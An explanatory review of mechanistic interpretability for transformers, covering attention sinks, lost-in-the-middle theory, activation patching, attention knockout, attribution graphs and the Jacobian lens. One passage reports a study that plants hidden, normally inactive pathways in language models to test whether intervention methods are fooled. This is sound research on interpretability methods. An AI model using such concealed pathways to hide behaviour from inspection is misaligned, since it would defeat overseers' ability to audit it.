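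The walker also shows how much influence can travel along indirect paths through the tokens in between, which Lee and Clark call the runway. Only one in 999 walks from position 1,000 to position 1 gets there in a single jump. With even attention, lowering token 1,000's direct weight on token 1 would hardly reduce token 1's influence on it, because nearly all of that influence arrives through other tokens.

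### Attention sinks

In trained models, many heads give most of their attention to the first token, even when that token is a start marker with no meaning of its own. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero et al.) reports that the start marker gets almost 80 percent of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, and that about 80 percent of the model's heads form strong sinks.

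"Why do LLMs attend to the first token?" argues that sinks are useful because they limit mixing. If every token gives the sink a weight of 0.8, all other positions share the remaining 0.2. A path with one jump between ordinary positions then carries a fifth of what it would carry without the sink, and a path with three jumps carries 1/125. Sinks therefore weaken paths through intermediate positions more than the direct path.

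For instance, one head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker. The apostrophe has the longest value vector in the example and the start marker has the shortest, so by default the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

A position can therefore get most of the attention with little effect on the result. The start marker can't carry information about the text, and in this head it contributes little even as a constant. The clustering theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes an identity value matrix, which gives every value vector full length. Under that assumption, more attention to token 1 would pull the other tokens towards it faster.

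To test the idea, Barbero and colleagues tried their one-word change in Gemma 7B with and without the start marker. Without the marker, the change spread much further through the other positions, and the attention patterns became smoother. This supports their explanation, although removing the marker also gives the model unfamiliar input, which could disturb it in other ways.

Their bound also grows with depth, the number of heads and the length of the text. They therefore expected stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. They report finding the first in the Llama 3.1 family and the second in models they trained themselves. Sinks formed regardless of how they included the start marker in training, but they formed in a different way when the marker always came first.

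### Lost in the middle

Experiments have also found an advantage for the end of the text. Researchers hid one relevant fact among distracting passages and asked a question that depended on it. Models answered best when the fact was near the beginning or the end and worst when it was in between, a pattern known as "lost in the middle".

Duerinckx, Geshkovski and Rossi (2026), in *Kinetic Theory for Transformers and the Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomenon*, derived a curve of this shape from a simple model. Each of N tokens is a point on a circle with an angle θ_j, which changes by

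dθ_j/dt = (1/Z_j) Σ_{k<j} e^(−λ(j−k)/N) φ′(θ_j − θ_k), with φ(θ) = e^(β cos θ)

φ′ is the derivative of φ, and its sign makes token j turn towards the earlier tokens. The factor with λ represents ALiBi, a position code that lowers the weight of distant tokens. With λ = 1, the last token gives its nearest neighbour about 2.7 times as much weight as the first token. Z_j is the sum of these position factors. Unlike the softmax denominator, it doesn't include the attention scores.

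Duerinckx and colleagues define a retrieval score by representing a vocabulary of M words as M evenly spaced points on the circle. They choose a source position, let the system run until time t, and check which word the last token is nearest to. The score is the probability, over many random texts, that this word matches the one at the source position. For the calculations, they replace the sharp boundary between words with a smooth one.

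Nothing in this model marks the source as relevant, and the text contains no question, so the score measures how strongly the last token depends on a given earlier token by default.

### Why the source position disappears in the mean-field limit

The last token responds to a weighted average of all the earlier ones, and any single token makes up only about 1/N of that average, where N is the number of tokens. In the mean-field limit, N goes to infinity and this share goes to zero, so the last token becomes independent of any particular source. The score is therefore the same wherever the source is. The limit still describes how the tokens at each position are distributed, but not how two individual tokens depend on each other.

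Duerinckx and colleagues therefore calculate the next term. If the starting tokens are independent and uniformly distributed, and σ is the source position as a fraction of the text, then

score = √(π/2)/M + √(2π)/(MN) · S(σ) + smaller terms

The first term is the chance level. All the dependence on position is in S, which is a weighted sum over n = 1, 2, 3, … of the functions

g_n(σ) = λe^(−λ(1−σ))/(1 − e^(−λ)) · Σ_{k≥0} c_n^(k+1) Y^k / (k!(k+1)!)

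with Y = log((e^λ − 1)/(e^(λσ) − 1)). Here c_n = t a_n, and a_n is n² times the nth Fourier coefficient of φ, which measures how strongly φ varies in a pattern with n peaks around the circle. Duerinckx and colleagues write the series as a Bessel function, but the series has a direct meaning. The term k = 0 is the direct effect of the source on the last token, and the term k is the effect through chains of k tokens in between.

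**Recency**, the greater influence of tokens near the end, comes from the factor in front of the series, which is the weight the position code gives to the source. This weight is largest for the most recent tokens. Without the position code (λ = 0), the weight is the same everywhere, and influence only falls from the start of the text to the end.

**Primacy**, the advantage of the start, comes from the indirect chains. An early token has more tokens after it, and each of them can pass on the early token's influence. In a text of 1,000 tokens with λ = 0, token 10 receives a total weight of about 4.7 from later tokens, while token 500 receives about 0.7. In the formula, Y is zero at the end of the text and grows without limit towards the start.

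### The theorem and its small-time condition

The theorem applies when λ > 0 and t is small enough that

t · max a_n ≤ min{ 3 − √3, 2(1 − e^(−λ)) }

S(σ) then grows without limit towards the start of the text, rises as σ approaches the end, and has exactly one minimum in between. For β = λ = 1, the condition allows times up to about 2.24. With M = 8, the formula gives these values of S:

| Source position | t = 1 | t = 2 |
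|---|---|---|
| 1% of the way through | 1.89 | 9.33 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 4.50 |
| 25% | 1.20 | 3.53 |
| 50% | 1.27 | 3.18 |
| 75% | 1.42 | 3.16 |
| Just before the end | 1.64 | 3.28 |

At t = 1, the lowest point is about a quarter of the way through the text. At t = 2, it is nearly two thirds of the way through, and the rise at the end is only about 4 percent. More layers let the indirect chains build up further, so the start gains influence relative to the end, as in the over-squashing limit. Beyond the bound 2(1 − e^(−λ)), the function g_n no longer rises towards the end, so the recency effect disappears.

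The condition also limits how much the tokens can cluster. In a version of the model without a mask, a slight unevenness with n bumps around the circle would at first grow like e^(a_n t). Since a_n t is at most 3 − √3, or about 1.27, any such pattern would grow less than fourfold. So the theorem covers an early phase, before clear clusters form.

The predicted effect is tiny. For 1,000 tokens, eight words and t = 1, the score is about 0.157 everywhere, and the values at 1 percent and 25 percent of the way through differ by about 0.0002. Trained models retrieve facts far better than chance because their attention depends on what the tokens mean. The theorem explains why a slight default bias has this shape, but not why that bias would visibly reduce a trained model's accuracy.

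The error bound is also weak near the start because it grows like 1/σ². It is small compared with the effect only for positions well beyond √N, which is about 32 in a text of 1,000 tokens. The limiting formula's unlimited growth towards the start therefore needn't hold for the first few tokens of a real text.

Some of the simplifications matter less. Duerinckx and colleagues get the same curve when all tokens start close to one point, with the same amount of random variation in each. They also found a U-shape when they simulated 48 tokens in more than two dimensions, with a full softmax and random matrices close to the identity. With other position codes that depend only on distance, primacy remains, and recency remains if the weight falls with distance at short range. The curve may then have more than one minimum, however. The theory doesn't cover rotary codes, which many language models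 use.

### Where the explanations differ

According to Duerinckx and colleagues, other recent theories also derive primacy and recency, using simplified or discrete-time models. One is *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, which also counts paths. Duerinckx and colleagues point out that neither tendency alone implies a single lowest point in the middle, because that depends on how the two balance.

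The theories discussed here largely attribute primacy to the causal mask, but they explain recency differently. In the circle model, recency comes from the position code. Barbero and colleagues (2024) suggest that models learn it because recent words are usually the most useful for predicting the next one. Testing networks with rotary codes before and after training would help decide between these explanations. If recency appears only after training, the position code can't be the whole cause.

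These results don't establish whether current models still retrieve facts less well from the middle of the context. The experiment that found the U-shape and the copying tests on Gemini 1.5 both date from 2024 or earlier, several model generations ago. Training can also change the attention weights, which the over-squashing bound takes as given and the circle model sets by a formula. A current model could therefore have learned to overcome the default bias and retrieve facts equally well from every position without contradicting any of these theorems.

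## What do interventions show about when information moves between positions?

A trained model can override any default bias towards the start or end of a text, so finding out which positions it uses requires experiments on the model itself. An intervention changes something partway through a forward pass to test how the output changes. Unlike a derivative, it can test a large change, and unlike a score computed with frozen attention, it can let the later attention weights change too. Intervening at different layers also shows when information moves between positions. If changing the vector at position 3 alters the answer at layer 10 but not at layer 20, then by layer 20 later positions have already received the information from position 3 that affects the answer.

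### Copying a vector from one run to another

Activation patching replaces the vector at one layer and position with a vector from another run, then computes the remaining layers as usual. In dynamical systems terms, it changes part of the state at one time step and lets the system continue.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) explains activation patching with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The model first runs on the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the experimenter saves its vectors. It then runs on the Colosseum prompt twice, once normally and once with a saved vector copied in. The two names must have the same number of tokens so that the positions line up.

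To measure the effect, let D be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". Then

effect = (D after copying − D for the Colosseum) / (D for the Eiffel Tower − D for the Colosseum)

If D is 4 for the Eiffel Tower run, −4 for the Colosseum run and 2 after copying, the effect is 6/8 = 0.75. An effect of 1 means that copying one vector gave the Colosseum run the same D as the Eiffel Tower run.

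Repeating this for every layer and position gives a map. The architecture determines the entries before the first layer and after the last, so the experiment is needed only for the layers in between. Before the first layer, the prompts differ only in the name, so copying the name's vectors must have an effect of 1 and copying any others must have no effect. After the last layer, only the vector at the final position determines the next word.

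Suppose that the name is a single token in a four-layer model. Attention carries 30 percent of the difference from the name to the last position in layer 2 and the other 70 percent in layer 3, and the two contributions simply add up. The map is then:

| When the vector is copied | At the name | At "is" | At "in" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
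| After layer 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The information moves at the layers where the effect shifts from one column to another. In a real model, the effects in a row need not add up to 1, because the parts of the network interact.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of copying also matters. Copying a vector from the run with the right answer into the other run tests whether the vector is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. If a later component needs information from both A and B, restoring only one does not bring back the answer, but damaging either one breaks it. If A or B alone is enough, restoring either one brings back the answer, but damaging only one does not break it.

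A map also covers only what differs between the two prompts. Comparing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" locates information about the landmark, while comparing it with its Italian translation locates information about the language. Neither comparison would find a component that makes the model answer with a place, because that component does the same thing in both runs.

### Causal tracing of facts

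In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) made such maps for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Their method, causal tracing, adds random noise to the starting vectors of the subject (such as "The Space Needle") instead of using a second prompt, then restores one vector at a time.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last position of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the last position.

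The evidence for the MLPs depends on the method. When Zhang and Nanda swapped subjects in 145 pairs of prompts instead of adding noise, the clear peak in the MLP effects around layer 16 mostly disappeared. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise gives the network vectors unlike any it processed in training and so breaks its usual mechanisms. They don't call the noise results false, though, and swapping gave the sharper peak in some arithmetic tasks.

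The answer also depends on the model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Qwen, the early attention layers contribute more to factual recall than the MLPs do at the subject's last token.

Meng and colleagues supported their conclusion by changing the weights of one middle MLP to edit facts, for example to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) objects that a successful edit doesn't show that the chosen location was necessary or the best one. The edit therefore adds little evidence that the model normally retrieves the fact there.

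### Cutting connections

Causal tracing finds vectors that are sufficient to restore an answer. Attention knockout can test when information leaves those vectors by cutting the connections between positions. It sets the attention score for a pair of positions to minus infinity in chosen layers, so the softmax gives that pair a weight of zero.

The remaining weights still add up to one, so they increase. In the three-token example, token 3 gave the three tokens weights of 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42 and received (1.27, 0.58). Cutting its connection to token 1 changes the weights to 0, 0.27 and 0.73, and token 3 receives (0.73, 1). The second coordinate rises even though token 1 had contributed nothing to it. A knockout therefore measures the combined effect of removing one source and increasing the weights on the others.

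Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used knockouts on prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". They tested GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model answered correctly. They stopped the last position from attending to either the subject or the other words in a window of layers, nine for GPT-2 XL and five for GPT-J, and moved the window through the network.

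Cutting off the last position from the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent, with the largest drops in the middle and upper layers. Cutting it off from the other words lowered the probability by 35 to 45 percent, with the largest drops in earlier layers. Information about the relation ("is owned by") therefore seems to reach the last position before information about the subject. This held when the sentence put the subject and relation in a different order, so the sequence across layers doesn't depend on word order.

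Before the transfer, the vector at the subject's last token already encoded a lot of information related to the subject. Geva and colleagues converted this vector into a ranking of words, as if it were the model's final output. In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 words were associated with the subject, such as "Marvel" and "Stark" for Iron Man.

The windows make the timing approximate, and the knockouts cut only direct connections. Some information about the subject may already have moved to the words after it. Cutting off those words would also remove that information, so part of the early drop may come from losing information about the subject rather than the relation.

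*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) cuts one kind of connection at a time in windows of four layers, for example from an option's marker to the option's name. As a control, it compares the damage with that from cutting other kinds of connection in the same layers. If every cut did equal damage, we could not attribute the effect to a particular route.

Knockouts can also reveal transfers in widely separated layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies tokens that make a 32-layer model switch languages, and sets the keys and values at those tokens to zero in different layers. Layers 0 and 17 were critical, while masking only the late layers had no effect, because attention had already carried the information onwards. A zero key gives an attention score of zero instead of minus infinity, so the masked tokens can still take weight away from others, which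 they couldn't do if the connection were fully cut.

Cutting every attention connection from a position isolates it completely, except in hybrid models. *Sightline* (2026) notes that state-space layers in these models also carry information between positions.

Blocking attention between positions in early layers can change where a later head attends. In GPT-2 small, one head in the fifth layer attends almost entirely to the previous token. It still does so when each group of ten neighbouring positions shares one position code, so it must get precise position information from another source. Blocking attention from every fifth position to the one before it in the first four layers disrupts the head's pattern, even with the position codes intact. Earlier heads therefore supply information that this head uses to find the previous token.

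### Isolating one path

Ordinary patching lets a change affect everything after it. Path patching passes the change to one chosen component and gives all the others their original inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two cases that only path patching can tell apart. In the first, component A affects the output C only through B, while in the second, A affects C directly and B strengthens or weakens that effect. Patching A changes C in both cases, but patching only the direct path from A to C changes it only in the second.

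A made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" illustrates the method. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron detects the combination and raises the score of "Prize". In a run on random words, restoring only the head's output from the "Nobel Peace" run doesn't bring back "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron's output does, but it doesn't show which positions the information came from.

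Restoring the two paths from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is also enough, and it identifies both sources. Damaging every path except those from "Nobel" to the head, from the head to the neuron, and from "Peace" to the neuron doesn't break the answer.

The finer method matters in real models. Zhang and Nanda patched the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier work had identified three main heads that copy the name to the end. Single-head patching, measured by the difference in scores, detected only one of them.

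### When do earlier positions stop mattering?

The dependency cone allows the vector at any layer below the last to influence later positions. Experiments suggest that trained models use the upper layers much less for this.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, changed the vectors at all positions before the current one, starting at some layer k. In one version, they froze the vectors, so later layers kept attending to the layer-k values. In another, they replaced the layer-k vectors with noise of the same length. They also skipped attention in all layers from k onwards. The table shows roughly how many of the 32 layers had to run normally before performance returned to its usual level.

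| Task and model | Frozen | Noise | No attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cities, three models | 15 | 20–25 | 20–25 |
| Adding and subtracting single digits, Llemma 7B | 16 | 29 | Never |
| Questions about a passage, Llama 2 7B | 18–20 | 25–27 | 27 |
| Questions about a passage, Mistral 7B | 30 | Never | Never |

Frozen vectors keep the information that earlier layers put in them, while noise destroys it. So for capital cities, the earlier positions need no further processing after about layer 15, but the last position keeps reading from them until layer 20 or later.

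A patching test is consistent with this. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz asked models for the capital of Italy and replaced the vector for "Italy" with the one for "France" from another prompt. In the lower layers, this changed the answer to "Paris". In roughly the top third, the replacement had no effect and the models still answered "Rome".

They describe two phases: a model first gathers information from earlier tokens, then processes it internally. The results for questions about capitals fit this description, but the models needed attention almost to the end for sums, and Mistral needed normal processing almost throughout for questions about a passage. The boundary between the phases depends on the task and the model, and some combinations have no clear boundary.

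Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems. They skipped one layer at every position up to a certain point in the text and measured how much the later layers' outputs changed at the positions after that point. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network barely changed these outputs, except for a few layers near the top. But the second-half layers mattered about as much as most earlier ones for predicting the next word at their own position. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly refines each position's own prediction.

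They also took individual prompts in Llama 3.1 8B and replaced one position's vector at one layer with an average vector. In an arithmetic problem, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the network and had little effect after that. The later steps of the calculation did not use later layers than the earlier steps did. The results were less clear for a question that required combining two facts.

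This puts the end of reading earlier than Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's noise test does, especially for arithmetic. One possible reason is that erasing one position leaves copies of the same information at other positions, while the noise test changes all the earlier positions at once. The models and problems also differ, so running both tests on the same model and problems would help separate these explanations.

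Given these results, the best places to start tracing influence are the lower and middle layers of earlier positions. Upper-layer activations at those positions can affect a later word, but usually have little effect in the models tested here. The search should extend to higher layers at the last position, because it has to read from the others.

### Why a head looked where it did

Copying vectors and cutting connections test one route at a time, while an attribution graph is meant to show the whole computation for a prompt. Each node is a feature active at one layer and position, and each edge is the estimated influence of one feature on a later one.

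*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI company Anthropic built its first graphs. Anthropic replaced the MLPs with transcoders, networks trained to imitate an MLP using features that are mostly inactive. It also held all attention weights at their values from the original run, to make the influence of one feature on another linear. Each edge sums the influence along the routes through every combination of heads.

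Freezing the attention weights leaves out why a head attended to a position. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", it predicts "Sally". The original graph had a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the prediction. That edge is correct but explains little, because it doesn't show why attention selected that word over the others in the text.

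The 2025 method takes the attention score apart. Before the softmax, the score is a product of the two positions' vectors, x_iᵀ W x_j, where W combines the query and key matrices. If a sparse autoencoder writes x_i as a sum of features a_m u_m and x_j as a sum of features b_n v_n, then

score(i, j) = Σ_m Σ_n a_m b_n (u_mᵀ W v_n) + terms for biases and errors

Every pair of features has its own contribution. The largest ones show which feature at the reading position matched which feature at the source.

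Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to an edge. An edge that spans many layers can pass through too many sequences of heads to list, so they place features at every layer. Each edge then covers only one layer and passes through at most one attention step. The drawback is that edges through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

For "Aunt Sally", the method found two stages. At the first "Sally", some heads attend to the title before it and record that it was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names, especially names of aunts and uncles. To check this, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "name of aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally", but only in its effect on the relevant heads' attention scores. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

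In another case, the model's answer depended on which heads attended to a token. When the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and others do so if they don't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads' queries changed which heads attended and flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". A graph with frozen attention could show influence from "banana" in both cases but not why the answers differed.

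Kamath and colleagues' method explains attention scores better than it explains attention weights, because a position's weight also depends on the scores of all its competitors. They still have to look for the important competitors by hand. Rotary position codes add another influence that the features don't contain.

Other researchers look for a few directions that control a head's attention instead of starting with a large list of features. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, search for low-dimensional features that earlier components write into tokens and that attention then uses. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split the space of queries and keys into a few interpretable parts. Attention scores are high when the query and key align in these parts.

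Single heads may be the wrong unit for these explanations. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained replacement features that could each use a combination of heads in an 18-layer model. Limiting each feature to one head usually required two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. They also found signs that attention features spread across layers, which would make it harder to identify a single layer where a transfer happens.

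### Training a model to use fewer connections

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) changed the model to make its routes easier to trace. They gave every connection between two positions a gate that is either open or closed. The gate opens with probability σ(q_i · k_j), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a closed gate sets the attention weight to zero. They then trained the model further to minimise the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss below a set target.

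GPT-2 kept 0.22 percent of its connections, which in a 64-token text is fewer than ten per head on average. OLMo 7B kept 0.44 percent. The loss rose only slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 for OLMo 7B.

Draye and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of heads that accounted for 90 percent of the model's preference for the right answer. On a task of copying a letter sequence, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads, compared with 61 for the original. Across the other tasks and models, the original versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times as many heads as the sparse ones and 5.4 to 97 times as many connections between components.

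The sparse GPT-2 also had simpler attribution graphs. Explaining 90 percent of an edge took, on average, 16 times fewer pairs of positions within heads than in the original model. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80 percent of the influence from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original.

A closed gate doesn't remove every influence between two positions. In Draye and colleagues' formula, the softmax runs over all positions before the gates apply, so closing a token's gate blocks its value, but its key still affects the weights of other tokens. For example, if two tokens have equal scores and one gate is closed, the open token has a weight of 0.5. Lowering the closed token's score would raise that weight towards 1.

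The simpler routes were also found in a retrained model. Similar loss and benchmark scores don't show that the original model used the same routes, and it may have relied on many parallel ones. The method is most convincing for someone who plans to use the sparse model itself.

### Backup paths

A large effect from an intervention proves that the output depends, in that run, on what was changed. A component may have contributed even if removing it has little effect, because other components may compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later components made up for about 70 percent of what a removed component had contributed. At that rate, removing a head that adds 10 to the score of the right answer would lower the score by only about 3.

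Kamath and colleagues saw signs of this in the "Aunt Sally" example. They had to change 3 to 10 percent of all heads to stop the model from predicting "Sally". When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) also finds redundant paths in GPT-2 small on the task with John and Mary.

Geva and colleagues' knockouts are less vulnerable to this problem because they cut a connection in every head over several layers, but information can still travel indirectly through another position. To show that a position is unimportant, one would have to cut all its outgoing connections from the layer of interest upwards.

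### Unnatural states

An intervention can also put the network in a state that no text produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all the vectors that text produces lie in a disc of radius 1. Replacing the second coordinate of (1, 0) with that of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues found that several common intervention methods produce vectors outside the normal range. These vectors are harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but they can also activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

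Copying a whole vector avoids this problem at the patched position, since the vector comes from a real run. But a patched run combines a vector from the Eiffel Tower prompt with vectors from the Colosseum prompt, and there may be no text that produces this combination.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how misleading such states can be. They added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models' answers didn't change, but unusual internal states could activate them. After each intervention, Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to see whether the result depended on them.

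Methods that search for an effective intervention carried the greatest risk of misleading successes. One such method, distributed alignment search, looks for the directions in a vector that change the answer when swapped between runs. On a task about "he" and "she", 81 to 100 percent of its successes relied mainly on the hidden pathways, for the types of pathway whose activity was visible in individual units. Simple measures of how far the changed vector lay from natural ones identified the misleading successes on that task less well than chance.

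In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on units outside their natural range. In unmodified Qwen2.5 7B, the figure was about 30 percent for one restricted version of the search on a grammar task. The GPT-2 and Pythia results are reassuring for ordinary patching, but the test could miss pathways in which every unit stays within its natural range and only the combination is unusual.

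Removing many features at once can give results that are hard to interpret. *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* traces a chain of features for text inside brackets. In another sentence, removing this chain lowered the probability of a closing bracket from 42 percent to almost zero. But removing every feature outside the traced chains ruined the output. The experiment doesn't show whether this happened because the chains are incomplete or because the network can't work in such an unusual state.

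A control position can rule out general disruption as the explanation for an intervention's effect. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) applied the same interventions at two neighbouring positions in Gemma 3. The interventions moved the vectors at both positions away from their natural values by similar amounts, but had very different effects on the confidence the model expressed. Disruption alone would not explain that difference, though a hidden pathway at one of the positions still could.

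## What can be learned by following a small change forward through the layers?

Most methods so far trace an output back to what produced it. One can also start from a vector in the middle of the network, change it slightly and see which later outputs change. The path-sum formula gives the effect for one text and one pair of positions. The Jacobian lens averages these effects over many texts and positions, then converts the average into a list of words that the vector tends to make the model output.

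### The logit lens

The Jacobian lens builds on a simpler tool from 2020, the logit lens, which treats a vector from a middle layer as if it were the final one:

logit lens = softmax( W_U norm( h(l, j) ) )

Here norm is the model's final normalisation, and W_U is the unembedding, the matrix that turns the last vector into a score for every token. Geva and colleagues used the same idea to find words associated with a subject. *U-Space* (2026) points out that this method implicitly replaces all the remaining layers with the identity.

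That is reasonable near the end of the network, where the remaining layers change little, but it can fail earlier. Suppose the score of "spider" is the second coordinate of the final vector, while a middle layer stores the concept in the first coordinate, as (1, 0). The remaining layers then add the first coordinate to the second, so the final vector is (1, 1) and "spider" scores 1. The logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0 at the middle layer because it takes the second coordinate before the remaining layers have changed it.

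### From derivatives to a lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaced the identity with an average Jacobian. They run the model on a text, pick a vector h(l, j), and calculate how a small change to it would change the final-layer vectors at position j and every later position. They repeat this for all positions in 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, and average the resulting matrices:

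M_l = average over texts and positions i ≥ j of ∂h(L, i)/∂h(l, j)

To read a vector from layer l, they multiply it by M_l and then proceed as in the logit lens:

Jacobian lens = softmax( W_U norm( M_l h(l, j) ) )

In the spider example, M_l has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), so it turns (1, 0) into (1, 1) and gives "spider" its correct score.

Computing full Jacobians takes many backward passes, but researchers only need to do it once per model. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, ten texts were enough to beat the logit lens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they measured the effect on the vectors just before the last layer, because including that layer sometimes added noise. Holding the attention weights fixed made little difference to the quality of the readings.

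Every word has its own direction at each layer, given by a row of W_U M_l. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains the exact meaning of this direction, which follows because the average of the derivatives is the derivative of the average. Adding the same small nudge in every context raises the word's score the most on average when the nudge is in this direction, apart from the rescaling in the final normalisation. In any single context, a different direction may raise the score more.

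Later positions are included because a model often prepares a concept well before outputting it. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda (2026) gives the example of "Michael Jordan". The model may retrieve "basketball" at the word "Jordan", even though the next word is unlikely to be "basketball".

### Reading a hidden step and swapping it

*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on Hugging Face, compares the two lenses on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" in Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and a spider-related word ranks first from layer 22 to 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replace it. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

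The lens can also show the order in which a model computes things. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. At the final position, the first intermediate result, 21, reached the top of the list at around 71 percent of the network's depth. The second, 42, reached the top at around 79 percent, and the answer, 49, did so only in the last layers.

To test whether the model uses such intermediate concepts, they swapped one for another. Suppose the directions for "spider" and "ant" are the first two coordinate axes and a vector is (5, 1, 2). The swap changes it to (1, 5, 2), leaving the third coordinate unchanged. Sonnet 4.5's answer changed from 8 to 6 when they did this on a prompt asking how many legs a web-spinning animal has.

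Across 50 such questions, the answer matching the new concept became the model's top prediction 54 percent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answers directly, by a median of about 17 percent of the model's depth. This suggests that the model uses the concept before it has the answer, which helps address the worry that the spider direction might already contain some of the answer "8".

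These changes are large, so a derivative alone would not guarantee the result. But the researchers made each swap at all positions at once, so the experiment shows that the concept matters but not at which position.

### Where the readings are noise

Both lenses give mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. In Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens shows meaningful intermediate concepts from about 38 to 92 percent of the depth. After that, both lenses mostly show the next word.

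Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the early layers lack concepts that the model could express in words, or whether the averaged Jacobian fails to detect them across so many layers. They also found that the word directions in the early layers lie in a small subspace. This would make different words hard to tell apart, and it would fit the narrowing Fernando and Guitchounts found when they multiplied the Jacobians of many layers.

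In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues checked the boundary without using the lens. They replaced the starting vector of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' vectors and gradually changed the proportions, using 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. In the early layers, the vector at that position shifted roughly in proportion to the mixture. From about 38 percent of the way through the layers, it stayed close to its value for one country or the other and switched abruptly when the mixture crossed a threshold.

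So something in the model does change at that depth, though this doesn't prove that the earlier layers contain no readable concepts. The result also shows that what happens to a small change depends on the starting point. Near the threshold, a slight change in the mixture grows enough to produce a different country, while elsewhere it mostly fades.

### Lyapunov exponents over a few dozen layers

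Dynamical systems theory measures such growth with Lyapunov exponents. If a small change has length δ_0 at first and δ_T after T steps, its finite-time Lyapunov exponent is

χ = (1/T) log( δ_T / δ_0 )

A change that grows eightfold over three layers has an exponent of log(8)/3 ≈ 0.69, so it doubles at each layer on average. A negative exponent means the change shrinks. The classical exponent is the limit as T goes to infinity, so it isn't defined for a network with a fixed number of layers. Farid's growth factor of about 3 per layer for the most stretched direction in a trained Pythia model corresponds to a finite-time exponent of about 1.1.

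In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) apply this idea by treating depth as time and token position as space. In context c, the matrix K(c, τ) gives the effect of a small change at one position on the final layer τ positions further on. The lens averages K over contexts and lags τ.

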